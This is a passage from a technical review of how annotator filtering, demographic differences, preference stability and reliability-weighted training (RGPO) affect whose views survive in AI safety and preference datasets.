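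Accuracy gives equal weight to keeping a spammer and removing a non-spammer, but someone collecting labels may worry more about spam than about lost opinions. That person might accept a filter if 40% of the people it removes are spammers, which is still better than chance. The remaining labels give a better measure of the harm from filtering. For each item, Fleisig and colleagues compared the average label after filtering with the average among the known non-spammers. All the methods eventually increased this error, and they advise removing fewer than 5% of annotators.

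A hypothetical item shows how a filter can make the error worse. Suppose 34 of 104 honest raters call a reply unsafe (33%), and 19 spammers call everything safe. The spammers reduce the share of "unsafe" ratings to 28%. Removing 12 of them would raise it to 31%. If a filter instead removes 12 of the honest raters who said "unsafe", it pushes the average further towards the majority's answer, and the share falls to 20%.

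The spread of opinion also shrank. Fleisig and colleagues measured it by entropy, $-\sum_k p_k\ln p_k$, where $p_k$ is the share of annotators who chose label $k$. Entropy is zero when everyone gives the same label and highest when the labels are equally common. The average entropy of the items generally fell as the filters removed more annotators, and it fell fastest with CrowdTruth, the only one of the three methods designed to allow for disagreement. Removing people who click at random should lower entropy, so a fall is not bad in itself. Removing people who always give the most common answer should raise it.

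They also measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the filtered labels and the non-spammers' labels, which is zero when the two distributions match. On the survey, the divergence stayed fairly steady and then rose with all three methods. It fluctuated too much on DICES to show a clear trend.

Entropy can also describe one person's answers across all items. Most of the marked spammers scored like everyone else on this measure, MACE and CrowdTruth. Those who stood out, mainly on DICES, had unusually low entropy because they kept repeating the same answer. Fleisig and colleagues conclude that identifiable spammers are less random than honest annotators, the opposite of what many filters assume. But repeating the same answer was one of the reasons for flagging a rater on DICES, so part of this finding follows from how the spammers were chosen. The evidence that most spammers are hard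 to recognise from their ratings does not have this problem, particularly on the survey.

### Random and fixed spam

Fleisig and colleagues replaced the real spammers with simulated ones to find out which kind of spam the filters can detect. Some simulated spammers gave random answers, while the others always gave the most common answer in the dataset.

All three methods detected random spammers well on both datasets, and kappa performed best on DICES. Their accuracy peaked when they removed as many annotators as there were spammers. Fixed spammers were harder to find, and all three methods failed on the survey. On DICES, MACE identified every fixed spammer, but CrowdTruth and kappa did worse than removing nobody.

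MACE failed on the survey because the same answer was the most common one for most of the questions. A spammer who gave that answer every time matched MACE's inferred truth on nearly every question and so appeared competent. Honest respondents varied their answers, so MACE ranked them below the spammers, even though theirs were the opinions the survey was meant to collect.

Fleisig and colleagues similarly explain kappa's failure by saying that someone who always gives the most common answer often agrees with others. That is true of plain agreement, but kappa corrects for it. If one person always says "safe" and another says "safe" 60% of the time, both $p_o$ and $p_e$ are 0.6 and kappa is zero. If both always say "safe", the formula gives 0/0, so the result may depend on how the software handled such pairs. If it counted them as perfect agreement, a large group of fixed spammers would raise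 one another's scores. With the real spammers on DICES, kappa did about as well as MACE.

### Whether dissent follows group lines

If filters remove people who disagree, it matters whether those people have something in common, and one DICES conversation suggests that they can. A user tells the chatbot, "let's look for the lynching tree", and the chatbot replies cheerfully. Homan and colleagues report that 70% of the 23 Black raters judged this unsafe, compared with 36% of the 25 White raters. They chose the example to illustrate a large difference, so it does not show how common such differences are.

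In *GRASP*, Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023) looked for groups of raters with shared views across all 350 conversations, using the 104 raters left after the quality check. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. Their group association index divides agreement within a group by the group's agreement with everyone else. A value above 1 means that members agree with each other more than with outsiders.

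| Group | Raters | Agreement within the group | Agreement with others | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 47 | 0.187 | 0.175 | 1.07 |
| Women | 57 | 0.160 | 0.175 | 0.92 |
| Latine raters | 22 | 0.215 | 0.189 | 1.14 |
| White men | 9 | 0.218 | 0.173 | 1.26 |
| Latine women | 12 | 0.238 | 0.199 | 1.20 |
| White women | 16 | 0.114 | 0.152 | 0.75 |
| Asian women | 9 | 0.073 | 0.134 | 0.54 |

Neither gender nor age on its own made a significant difference. White men stood out as a group, partly because they chose "safe" about three times as often as "unsafe", compared with about twice as often for all raters. Their index was the only one in the table that remained significant after the researchers corrected for testing many groups, and it is based on nine people. Asian women agreed with other raters more than with one another, so the category does not describe a shared opinion among them.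 In a much larger dataset on offensive posts, with 4,309 raters from eight world regions, the indices for North America, Western Europe and Sub-Saharan Africa ranged from 1.22 to 1.36 and remained significant after the correction.

*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) infers the rules behind each group's safety labels. Most demographic groups had rules that marked content as unsafe when the majority had labelled it safe, so a model trained on majority labels would not learn those rules. However, the method can only find rules that make content look less safe, so it would miss a minority that is more permissive than the majority.

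Prabhakaran, Davani and Díaz (2021), in *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets*, measured how well majority voting represents individual annotators. About a third of the 1,481 annotators in a sentiment dataset had very low agreement with the majority label. For labels of disgust in another dataset, 27 of 82 annotators had a kappa below 0.3. Some of these annotators may have been careless, but agreement in the sentiment dataset also differed by race, with an average kappa of 0.42 for White annotators and 0.37 for Black annotators ($p=0.03$). Differences by gender and political affiliation were not significant.

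The racial gap is small compared with the spread within each group (standard deviations of 0.26 and 0.27). If the scores are normally distributed, there is about a 45% chance that a randomly chosen Black annotator agrees with the majority more than a randomly chosen White annotator does. A filter can still make a small gap more noticeable, because it removes only the annotators with the lowest scores. Under the same assumption, removing everyone with a kappa below 0.1 would exclude 16% of the Black annotators and 11% of the White ones.

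Pei and Jurgens found that offensiveness ratings in POPQUORN differed by 0.29 points between Black and White participants, and by 0.31 points between people aged 60 to 64 and those under 25. The 0.02-point difference between women and men was not significant.

Pei and Jurgens also compared each group's average ratings with the comments' existing offensiveness scores from an earlier project. The correlation was 0.66 for White participants and about 0.4 for Black and Asian participants. They suggest that most of the earlier annotators were White. But a simpler explanation for much of the gap is the number of ratings in each average. Each comment had about nine ratings, and in a sample that mirrors the US population, roughly six come from White participants and one from a Black participant. An average of six ratings is much less noisy than a single rating. Individuals agreed only weakly on this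 task (an alpha of 0.29), so the difference in numbers alone could lower a correlation of 0.66 to between 0.4 and 0.5.

### How little demographics predict

Knowing how group averages differ is not enough to predict what one person will say. Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023), in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, tested this with 5,002 annotators who had judged whether online comments were toxic. Their baseline model had a separate output for each annotator. They added a layer for each demographic group, defined by gender, age, education or sexual orientation, and compared this model with one in which they assigned people to groups at random.

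The real groups gave no significant improvement over either the baseline or random groups. For men, the average F1 score, on which 100 is perfect, was 68.0 for the baseline, 67.7 with real gender groups and 67.6 with random ones. For women, the scores were 62.2, 62.3 and 62.4. However, the baseline had already learned from about 22 labels per person, and those labels may contain any information that a person's group would have added. The test also left out race, the characteristic on which the DICES and majority-voting studies found differences.

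A second study avoids both problems. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to predict individual ratings in five datasets, including DICES-350 and both of POPQUORN's rating tasks. They gave the model each annotator's demographics (age, gender, race and education), an identification number, or both. Demographics slightly improved predictions of new ratings by annotators seen in training, and the identification number improved them much more. For annotators not seen in training, demographics added almost nothing.

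The small benefit for familiar annotators was also misleading. It came mostly from people whose combination of characteristics was unique in the test data, so the description identified the individual. Common combinations brought no consistent gain. On DICES, though, the model had only 86 annotators to learn from when predicting new ones, so it could hardly have learned what a group of nine has in common.

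*Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations* (2024) reports that in many language tasks, demographic and similar personal variables explain less than 10% of the variance in people's labels. The group differences above are compatible with this. The gap of 0.05 between Black and White annotators' agreement with the majority, with standard deviations of about 0.26, would explain about 1% of the variance in agreement if the groups were the same size.

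Some of the weakness may come from false answers about demographics. In the survey by Huang, Fleisig and Klein, 52% of workers said that questions about age cause them to answer untruthfully, compared with 41.5% for gender and 32.2% for education. If people are recorded in the wrong group, the differences between groups look smaller than they are.

Collectors can therefore usefully compare removal rates across demographic groups, but this comparison will miss most of the problem. A filter could remove every annotator who holds a minority moral or political view without changing the demographic make-up of those who remain.

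### From ratings to preference data

Neither dataset contains comparisons between AI responses, where the filters could work better. Fixed spammers did well on the survey because one answer was the most common on almost every item. In preference data with a randomised order, a person who always picks the first response matches the better one only about half the time, so a latent-truth model should recognise that habit more easily than it did here. However, many preference comparisons have only a few labels, compared with 123 ratings for every DICES conversation, which makes every annotator's score less certain.

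Tests on comparisons still rely on simulated spammers. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (2026) reports a test on FaceAge, a set of paired comparisons, in which the researchers added spammers until they made up 44% of annotators. Ranking methods that estimate each annotator's competence held up best, while the plain Bradley–Terry model, which weights all annotators equally, became much less accurate. This is good evidence that reliability weighting can protect a ranking from heavy spam, but the test does not measure how the weighting affects annotators who sincerely hold minority preferences.

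There is also no sign that anyone attacked DICES or the survey. The people marked as spammers seem to have wanted to be paid for little effort, and the checks looked for signs of that, such as haste and copied text. A patient attacker could have passed those checks and been counted as an honest annotator. The accuracies therefore measure how well the filters found careless people, and a filter could score well while missing every attacker.

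## Studies of whether dissenting labels are real preferences

A filter that removes dissenters does little harm if most dissenting labels are slips or guesses, but a lot of harm if most of them express what people value. Researchers have tried to find out which is the case by checking whether people repeat their answers when they see an item again, and by searching disputed items for reasons a careful person might dissent.

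### Answers that change on repetition

Many people answer survey questions without holding an opinion. In a 1964 study, Philip Converse found that people's answers on several political issues correlated only weakly with their own answers at another time. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that preference data often have the same problem. It distinguishes non-attitudes, which are answers given without any preference, from constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever seems important.

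Ghafouri and colleagues tested this on two datasets with 100-point scales. PRISM contains ratings of chatbot replies by people from 75 countries. For *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people rate the harmfulness of 150 prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues paired each person's ratings of similar prompts and called a pair inconsistent if the ratings differed by at least 15 points. They found 136 inconsistent pairs out of 683 in PRISM (20%) and 240 out of 673 in PluriHarms (36%). The PRISM figure depends heavily on which pairs they count, since a larger pool of 43,933 pairs gives 55%.

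The PluriHarms figure overestimates instability. All 673 pairs of ratings come from seven pairs of prompts, and in four of these the researchers considered one prompt more harmful than the other. For example, one prompt asks how a school records grades, while its partner asks what personal details the school keeps about pupils. In about 106 of the 240 "inconsistent" pairs of ratings, the rater gave a clearly higher score to the prompt the researchers coded as more harmful, as a careful rater should.

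The other three pairs of prompts make the same request in different words, so they are a cleaner test. In these pairs, 29% of the ratings differed by more than 15 points and 17% by more than 30. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version.

PRISM also contains 44 cases in which someone rated the same prompt and reply at least 15 points apart. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as confusion about the task and 1 as a real but unsettled preference. One person rated the greeting "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100. Because the researchers selected these cases for their inconsistency, the cases do not show how often people change their answers.

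All 25 non-attitudes concerned greetings, thanks or factual questions, but only four of the 44 cases concerned values. This pattern is partly a result of the method, because the researchers considered whether a stable preference about such content was plausible. PRISM's participants also rated replies during conversations, so the same words may have followed different exchanges. The cases are good evidence that some people guess when rating trivial replies, but we can learn little from them about divisive items.

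Repeated ratings can also be quite stable. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two responses were, then rated the same pair again after a long delay, with the responses in reverse order. Their ratings changed by only 0.21 to 0.33 points on average on a five-point scale. But they were judging similarity, and people may be less sure of their preferences.

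In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two annotators rescored 250 texts for subjectivity. Their new scores correlated only moderately with their old ones, and the scores changed most on texts where the two annotators had disagreed most. Part of the original disagreement may therefore have come from unsettled opinions. But chance would produce some of this change, because an unusually large gap between two noisy scores tends to shrink when the texts are scored again.

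### Consistency and judgements of harm

Ghafouri and colleagues also asked whether inconsistent people judge harm differently. For this analysis they used a measure that requires no repeated ratings. Three language models sorted the PluriHarms prompts into themes such as privacy and self-harm. For each person $a$ and each theme $t$ with at least five prompts, the inconsistency ratio is

$$I_{at}=\frac{\text{variance of }a\text{'s ratings within theme }t}{\text{expected variance of as many randomly chosen ratings by }a}.$$

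A ratio near 1 means the person's ratings vary as much within a theme as across random prompts. People with below-median ratios rated prompts 13.19 points more harmful on average than people with above-median ratios. The correlation between the ratio and average harm ratings was −0.65. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistent raters are systematically more permissive.

But the ratio can be high for someone who never changes an answer. Suppose Dana and Eli rate ten prompts, five about weapons and five about cooking. Two of the weapons prompts ask for building instructions and three ask about history. Dana rates every weapons prompt 90 and every cooking prompt 10. Eli rates the two requests for instructions 90 and the other eight prompts 10. Both would give the same ratings a week later. Dana has a ratio of 0 and an average rating of 50, while Eli has a ratio of about 1.7 and an average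 of 26. The link between high ratios and permissive ratings could therefore arise because some people judge a prompt by its topic and others by what it asks for.

To see whether this affects majority labels, Ghafouri and colleagues simulated panels of five raters and counted a prompt as harmful if most of the panel rated it above 50. Compared with panels drawn from everyone, panels of people with low ratios reversed the label on 17 of 150 prompts, and panels of people with high ratios reversed it on 11. The paper's summary states that removing inconsistent annotators changes 18.6% of labels, but the low-ratio panels changed only 11%. The 18.6% figure is close to the total for both kinds of panel (28 of 150). The researchers did not test random halves of the raters, so some of these reversals may be due to chance on prompts where the vote was close.

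Filtering by this ratio would still affect whose views remain, because it would mostly remove permissive raters. Comparing demographic groups would not reveal this loss, because demographics, political views and psychological traits hardly predicted the ratio in a regression on 97 raters. This result is compatible with Li and colleagues' finding, in the same dataset, that education, experience of toxic content, and interactions between such traits and a prompt's content help explain disagreement about harm. A trait can influence what someone considers harmful without affecting how much their ratings vary within a theme.

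### What people disagree about

The case for treating dissent as preference starts with what annotators disagree about. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied the preference datasets MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Annotators preferred opposite responses on 39% of the comparisons in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, not counting those where nobody had more than a slight preference. Zhang and colleagues read samples of these comparisons and sorted the causes of disagreement into ten categories. A disagreement can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

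| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt has several reasonable readings | 20% | 22% |
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical depth | 10% | 10% |
| Refusing for safety reasons | 16% | 0% |
| Refusing for lack of ability | 4% | 4% |
| Answering or refusing | 5% | 4% |
| Different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
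| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than annotator error. Three of them independently categorised 50 new comparisons from each dataset and agreed moderately (kappas of 0.59 and 0.58). Most of the causes are matters of style, so the typical dissenter in these datasets may just prefer shorter answers. That is still a real preference, but ignoring it is less serious than ignoring a minority's moral views.

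The table cannot show how many labels were careless. Its last category covers errors in the responses, and no category covers annotators who did not read them. Zhang and colleagues inferred the causes of disagreement without asking the annotators. Two responses usually differ in length, so a reader could attribute a random click to a preference about length. The high rate of disagreement also does not prove that the annotators had different preferences. Four annotators with the same preferences would still disagree on 40% of comparisons if each made mistakes 12% of the time.

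People may also find several responses acceptable. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysians to judge responses to 107 prompts about life in Malaysia. For each prompt, three participants marked each of three responses as acceptable or not and gave a short reason. On 85 prompts (79%), at least two responses were each acceptable to two or more participants. A majority vote that keeps one winner would discard the other acceptable responses. The paper's example is the date of Malaysia's independence, which could be 1957, when Malaya became independent, or 1963, when the larger federation was formed.

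The 79% is weaker evidence than it seems. Participants accepted 625 of the 963 responses they judged, or 65%. If they had accepted responses at random at that rate, each response would have had a 72% chance of winning a majority, and about 80% of prompts would have had at least two responses with majority acceptance. The evidence for coherent views must therefore come from the written reasons, some of which give local, practical or cultural grounds for accepting a losing response.

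The study also suggests how annotators can dissent without holding opposing values. If someone finds both responses acceptable but has to choose one, the choice may be nearly random. A latent-truth model would count some of these choices as errors, even though the person has no objection to the majority's answer.

### Looking for reasons behind dissent

Pandya, Moosavi and Maynard (2024), in *Exploring the Influence of Label Aggregation on Minority Voices*, sampled 100 posts with disputed labels from each of two sexism datasets. An expert classified each disagreement as valid if the minority label had a reasonable justification, or as noise if the label seemed arbitrary. The expert judged 76% of the disagreements valid in EDOS, a dataset of posts from Gab and Reddit, and 69% in a dataset of tweets. Classifications by GPT-3.5, an older language model, matched the expert's in 87% of cases.

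This shows that someone could defend most of the minority labels, but not that the annotators had those reasons in mind. In EDOS, most of the valid disagreements arose because several categories of sexism fitted a post and annotators could choose only one. These annotators may agree completely about whether the post is sexist. In the tweets, the disagreements were closer to differences in values, such as whether it is sexist to compare women to delicate flowers.

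Pandya and colleagues also found that minority labels more often identified subtle or severe forms of sexism. Five categories, including dehumanisation and backhanded compliments, made up 26% of minority labels but only 11% of majority labels. Careless labelling could also produce such a gap, because someone choosing at random among EDOS's eleven categories of sexism would pick one of these five 45% of the time.

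The words that annotators highlight can help show what they were thinking. In HateXplain, a dataset of 20,148 posts, three people labelled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal and marked the words behind their decision. Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, report that in 405 of the 950 disputed posts in the test set (42.6%), annotators disagreed only over whether the post was hate speech or offensive. For 58% of the pairs who chose different labels on these posts, more than half of the words marked by either person were marked by both, and some pairs marked identical words.

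These annotators apparently read the same words but drew the line between offence and hatred in different places, which is evidence against inattention as the main cause of their disagreement. They may still have misunderstood the guidelines, and Muhumuza and colleagues acknowledge that three labels per post are too few to distinguish different thresholds from noise. When two people choose "hate speech" and one chooses "offensive", the third person may have misread the post.

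To tell the two explanations apart, a data collector has to follow the same people across many posts or ask them to label the same post again. Asking more people to label the post once would not help, as with the earlier 80/20 split.

### Asking annotators to review their own reasons

In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) asked annotators to reassess their own labels. The task was natural language inference, which means deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Four annotators labelled 500 items and wrote a one-sentence explanation for each label, 1,933 in all. At least a month later, they judged whether each explanation, including their own, made sense for its label, without seeing who had written it. The researchers count a label as an error if everyone who gave it rejects their own explanation for it.

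In one item, the text says that a newspaper insert might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents, and annotators judged whether it follows that inserts can cost as much as $5. One annotator originally called this a contradiction because the text mentions cents, not dollars. On review, two of the other three annotators accepted that explanation, but the annotator who gave it rejected it, so the label is an error. Two annotators had answered "neither" because the text gives no maximum price, and they stood by this.

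Annotators accepted 89% of their own explanations and found their own errors on 188 of the 500 items. Removing the errors left an average of 1.5 valid labels per item, so much of the disagreement remained. Agreement rose from 0.35 to 0.50 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Both mistakes and legitimate variation were common, even among annotators trained in linguistics.

Labels that few annotators chose were much more likely than average to be errors. About 15% of all the different labels given to items were errors, compared with 42 of the 100 labels that the fewest annotators had chosen. But removing all 100 would also remove 58 labels that at least one of the annotators who chose them still defended.

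Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, reanalysed the same data. On ambiguous items, the odds that a label departed from the consensus were about nine times as high, but the odds that annotators later rejected their own label were about a third lower. The ninefold increase is partly circular, because ambiguity was measured from the labels. The lower odds of rejection are more informative, since they suggest that annotators are not especially prone to regret their choices on disputed items. Chew and colleagues caution that stable disagreement can also come from unequal expertise or shortcuts that some annotators share.

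Annotators who reviewed reasons saw everyone's explanations, so a good argument from someone else may have changed their minds. This means the review doesn't purely test whether people repeat their own judgments. It is also slow, taking each annotator about 26 hours in the first round and 15 in the second. And the method has not yet been shown to work for preferences, where a reason such as "I like short answers" is hard to reject.

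### Self-consistency as a test

A cheaper option is to repeat some comparisons and count how often each person gives the same answer. Researchers seldom do this. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) cites a count in which only 56 of more than 80,000 papers on language processing reported this kind of reliability.

The test helps honest minorities because it compares people's answers with their own earlier answers, not with the majority's. The table uses the earlier example, in which a fifth of the comparisons are divisive and careful annotators make mistakes 5% of the time. It assumes that people do not remember their first answer and that the two responses swap places when a comparison is repeated. The last column gives the probability that an annotator chooses the same response both times on at least 16 of 20 repeated comparisons.

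| Annotator | Reliability score | Repeats an answer | Passes the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful majority member | 0.95 | 91% | 96% |
| Careful minority member | 0.77 | 91% | 96% |
| Attacker who copies the minority | 0.77 | 91% | 96% |
| Careless majority member | 0.77 | 65% | 11% |
| Honest majority member, undecided on two fifths of comparisons | 0.77 | 74% | 39% |
| Person who tosses a coin | 0.50 | 50% | Under 1% |
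| Person who always picks the first response | 0.50 | 0% | 0% |

Four of these people roughly fit the usual profile of a mediocre annotator, with a reliability score of 0.77. The test separates careful annotators with minority preferences from careless ones, which the score could not do. It does not stop an attacker who follows a plan, and most honest people who are often undecided fail it. Their answers carry little information on comparisons where they have no preference, but removing these people also discards their good judgements on the rest.

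Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each person's items, with at least 15 to 20 repeats per person and at least 20 other items before each repeat. In their example, repeating 5% adds $250 to a $5,000 budget. They propose giving inconsistent annotators less weight or excluding them, but say that nobody yet knows whether this improves reward models.

Consistency can also be misleading when labels have fixed meanings. Someone who marks every chatbot reply as "safe" is perfectly consistent, and the spammers who stood out in the tests on real annotators tended to repeat themselves this way. Golden questions would catch them. A sincere person can also be consistently wrong, for instance after misunderstanding the guidelines. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, like Coyne, treat disagreement as a likely error when a task has an observable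 answer, such as a word count, and a wrong count does not become a preference because an annotator repeats it.

A collector can reduce the harm to undecided people by applying the test to answers instead of annotators. If someone chooses A and later B on the same comparison, the collector can record a tie and keep that person's other labels. This works only for comparisons the person has answered twice, so covering every divisive item would double the number of labels needed for those items.

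## Training language models on reliability-weighted preferences

Preference datasets rarely contain repeated answers, so developers who want to discount careless labels usually have to judge annotators from single votes. Huang and colleagues do this with Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization (RGPO), presented at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026. RGPO fits a Dawid–Skene model to the votes, then uses it to determine what a language model should learn from each comparison and how strongly.

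### From votes to a training signal

RGPO builds on direct preference optimisation (DPO). For each comparison, DPO takes a prompt $x$, a chosen response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$. It compares the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, with a frozen copy from before training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$\Delta=\beta\left[\ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right],\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\ln\frac{1}{1+e^{-\Delta}}.$$

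Here $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the probability that a model gives response $y$ to prompt $x$, and a larger $\beta$ keeps the trained model closer to the frozen copy. The gap $\Delta$ acts as a difference in reward, so $1/(1+e^{-\Delta})$ is the Bradley–Terry probability that the chosen response beats the rejected one. This probability starts at one half because the two models are identical before training. Training raises it by making the chosen response more likely and the rejected one less likely, relative to the frozen copy.

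Suppose 80% of the votes favour response A. If developers train on every vote, the loss is lowest when the model gives A a probability of 0.8, but if they train only on the winner, the loss keeps falling as that probability approaches 1.

RGPO trains on winners, in five steps:

1. Each annotator's judgement becomes a vote for A, for B or for a tie. If annotators scored the responses separately, the difference between the scores decides.
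2. The Dawid–Skene updates estimate the probability of each of the three labels. The most probable one becomes the inferred preference. RGPO drops inferred ties, because DPO needs a winner.
3. The average of the diagonal of annotator $j$'s table becomes the reliability score $q_j$.
4. Among the annotators who did not vote for a tie, $P_A$ is the share of the total reliability that belongs to those who chose A, and $P_B=1-P_A$. Their agreement is $s=1+P_A\log_2P_A+P_B\log_2P_B$, which is 1 for a unanimous vote and 0 for an even split.
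5. The DPO loss for the comparison is multiplied by $\tfrac12(\tanh(s/\lambda)+1)$, where $\lambda$ is normally 1.

With $\lambda=1$, the weight ranges from 0.50 for an even split to 0.88 for a unanimous vote. A low weight makes training push less hard towards the winner, but the loss for that comparison still falls as the winner's predicted probability rises to 1.

### What happens to a dissenter

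In the earlier example, 20% of annotators belong to an honest minority, 20% of comparisons are divisive, and the reliability scores are 0.95 for the majority and 0.77 for the minority. The table shows the results of applying steps 2 to 5 to divisive comparisons with four votes each, assuming that nobody slips or votes for a tie.

| Majority and minority votes | Share of divisive comparisons | Plain vote | RGPO's inferred preference | Training weight |
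|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 0 | 41% | Majority's | Majority's | 0.88 |
| 3 and 1 | 41% | Majority's | Majority's (probability over 0.999) | 0.62 |
| 2 and 2 | 15% | Tie, not used | Majority's (0.97) | 0.50 |
| 1 and 3 | 2.6% | Minority's | Minority's (0.66) | 0.56 |
| 0 and 4 | 0.2% | Minority's | Minority's | 0.88 |

When one annotator disagrees with the rest, their vote weakens the training signal for the majority's answer, but no part of the training favours the answer they chose. The vote also counts as almost a full error in that annotator's table, because the adjustment for ambiguous comparisons works only when the model gives the two answers similar probabilities.

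Even splits are worse for the minority under RGPO than under a plain vote, which leaves these comparisons out. RGPO trains on the majority's answer with more than half the weight of a unanimous vote. Overall, the minority's answers get 20% of the training weight on divisive comparisons if every vote counts equally, 3.2% after a plain vote and 2.2% under RGPO. Most of this drop comes from choosing a winner, as it did with the panels of five.

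One of Huang and colleagues' examples follows this pattern. Four annotators compared two lists of ways to keep food warm and split two to two, but RGPO inferred that one list, response A, wins. The probabilities from step 2 summarise the conflicting votes, as intended, but RGPO then keeps only the most probable label and trains the model to prefer that response.

Inferring a tie can spare a minority, because the language model then learns neither side's answer. But the annotator model counts any preference stated on an inferred tie as an error, which lowers the annotator's reliability score. Someone who picks the inferred winner on every other comparison but never votes for a tie gets diagonal entries of 1, 1 and 0, and a score of 0.67. The average score of 0.646 on MultiPref therefore does not mean that annotators were right 65% of the time, and part of the shortfall may come from people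 who had clear opinions.

### Results on two benchmarks

Huang and colleagues trained on MultiPref (10,461 comparisons, 227 annotators) and HelpSteer2 (11,824 pairs), using only the helpfulness judgements. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), each MultiPref comparison has two votes from experts with a graduate degree in the relevant field and two from ordinary crowdworkers.

They trained two small models, Meta's Llama-3-8B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, with DPO and two of its variants, SimPO and IPO. SimPO omits the frozen copy of the model and adjusts for response length. IPO trains toward a fixed gap between the two responses instead of an ever larger one. For each combination of model and method, they compared RGPO with training on a plain vote.

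AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard measure how often a language-model judge prefers the trained model's response to one from an older GPT-4 model. AlpacaEval 2 has 805 instructions and also reports a length-controlled win rate, which corrects for the judge's bias toward long responses. Arena-Hard has 500 queries, which are more difficult. The table gives win rates in per cent for Llama-3-8B trained with DPO on MultiPref.

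| Training | AlpacaEval 2, raw | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the starting model) | 31.61 | 30.28 | 36.90 |
| Plain vote | 39.51 | 35.55 | 43.70 |
| Plain vote, without labels that annotators marked as unsure | 38.67 | 36.08 | 45.20 |
| Plain vote with agreement weights | 38.97 | 35.77 | 42.50 |
| Inferred preferences, no weights | 40.13 | 37.48 | 45.40 |
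| Full RGPO | 40.74 | 38.30 | 46.60 |

Across all datasets, models and variants, RGPO raised 32 of 36 win rates, 15 of them significantly. The other four, all for Qwen, fell by 0.4 to 1.1 points. For example, Qwen's Arena-Hard score with DPO on MultiPref fell from 78.2% to 77.1%. The largest gains came with SimPO, which was unstable on HelpSteer2. RGPO raised Llama's Arena-Hard score with SimPO on that dataset from 6.1% to 26.1%, still well below the 36.9% the model had before any training. The listed settings include only one random seed, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

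### Where the gains come from

The inferred preferences account for most of the improvement. They also produce more ties, which rise from 12.27% of comparisons under a plain vote to 29.03% under RGPO on MultiPref, and from 11.71% to 31.90% on HelpSteer2. This leaves 19% fewer MultiPref comparisons for training (7,424 instead of 9,177). Huang and colleagues also report that RGPO shortens training, which they attribute to the cleaner signal. But the time per pass through the data also fell by 19%, so the smaller dataset is enough to explain the shorter training.

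Huang and colleagues interpret the extra ties as ambiguous comparisons that a plain vote forces into a decision. This is plausible, since Zhang and colleagues found opposite preferences on 39% of MultiPref comparisons. But people also often say that two responses are equally good. Ties make up 26% of the individual votes in *ResponseRank*'s slightly smaller version of the dataset. Huang and colleagues do not report how many of the dropped comparisons divided people and how many left them indifferent.

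A useful control would keep the plain vote's winners and drop an equal number of closely contested comparisons. Without it, we can't tell how much of the gain comes from better labels and how much from leaving out hard cases. The nearest test in the study removed the 1,712 labels (4% of the total) that annotators had marked as "not confident" or "random guess". That filter achieved about half of RGPO's gain on Arena-Hard and a fifth of its gain on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2.

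The agreement weights matter less, and using them without the inferred preferences lowered the Arena-Hard score. Weighting each comparison by its raw agreement $s$ gives an evenly split comparison no influence. This weighting produced a length-controlled win rate of 35.54%, the same as a plain vote. Huang and colleagues think the raw weights are too small overall to train the model well. Setting $\lambda=3$, which by their formula keeps all weights between 0.50 and 0.66, gave the highest length-controlled win rate (39.08%), although Arena-Hard was slightly better with $\lambda=1$. These results give little evidence that contested comparisons need heavy discounting.

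None of this shows how the trained models treat people with minority preferences. Huang and colleagues attribute the lowest reliability scores mainly to a shortage of labels, but they do not publish the scores alongside the number of labels, so readers cannot check this. The average annotator supplied 184 labels, so a shortage of labels probably does not explain most of the scores between 0.5 and 0.8.

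They also give no results by annotator group, although MultiPref records which votes came from experts. The benchmarks can't replace such results because they measure the preferences of a language model judge. A model could score higher on them while matching the dissenters' preferences less well. A direct test would be to set aside some votes from low-scoring annotators before training and check whether RGPO makes the model better or worse at predicting them.

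### Six positions in place of a thousand people

HelpSteer2 does not identify its annotators, so Huang and colleagues treat a label's position in the list as if it were a person. All first labels belong to "annotator 0", all second labels to "annotator 1", and so on up to six. The reliability scores of these positions range from 0.479 to 0.699. They conclude that treating all annotators alike is a mistake, even in a small, curated team.

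Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) report in *HelpSteer2* that about 1,000 people produced the ratings. Each position combines ratings from many of them, so its score cannot measure any one person's carefulness.

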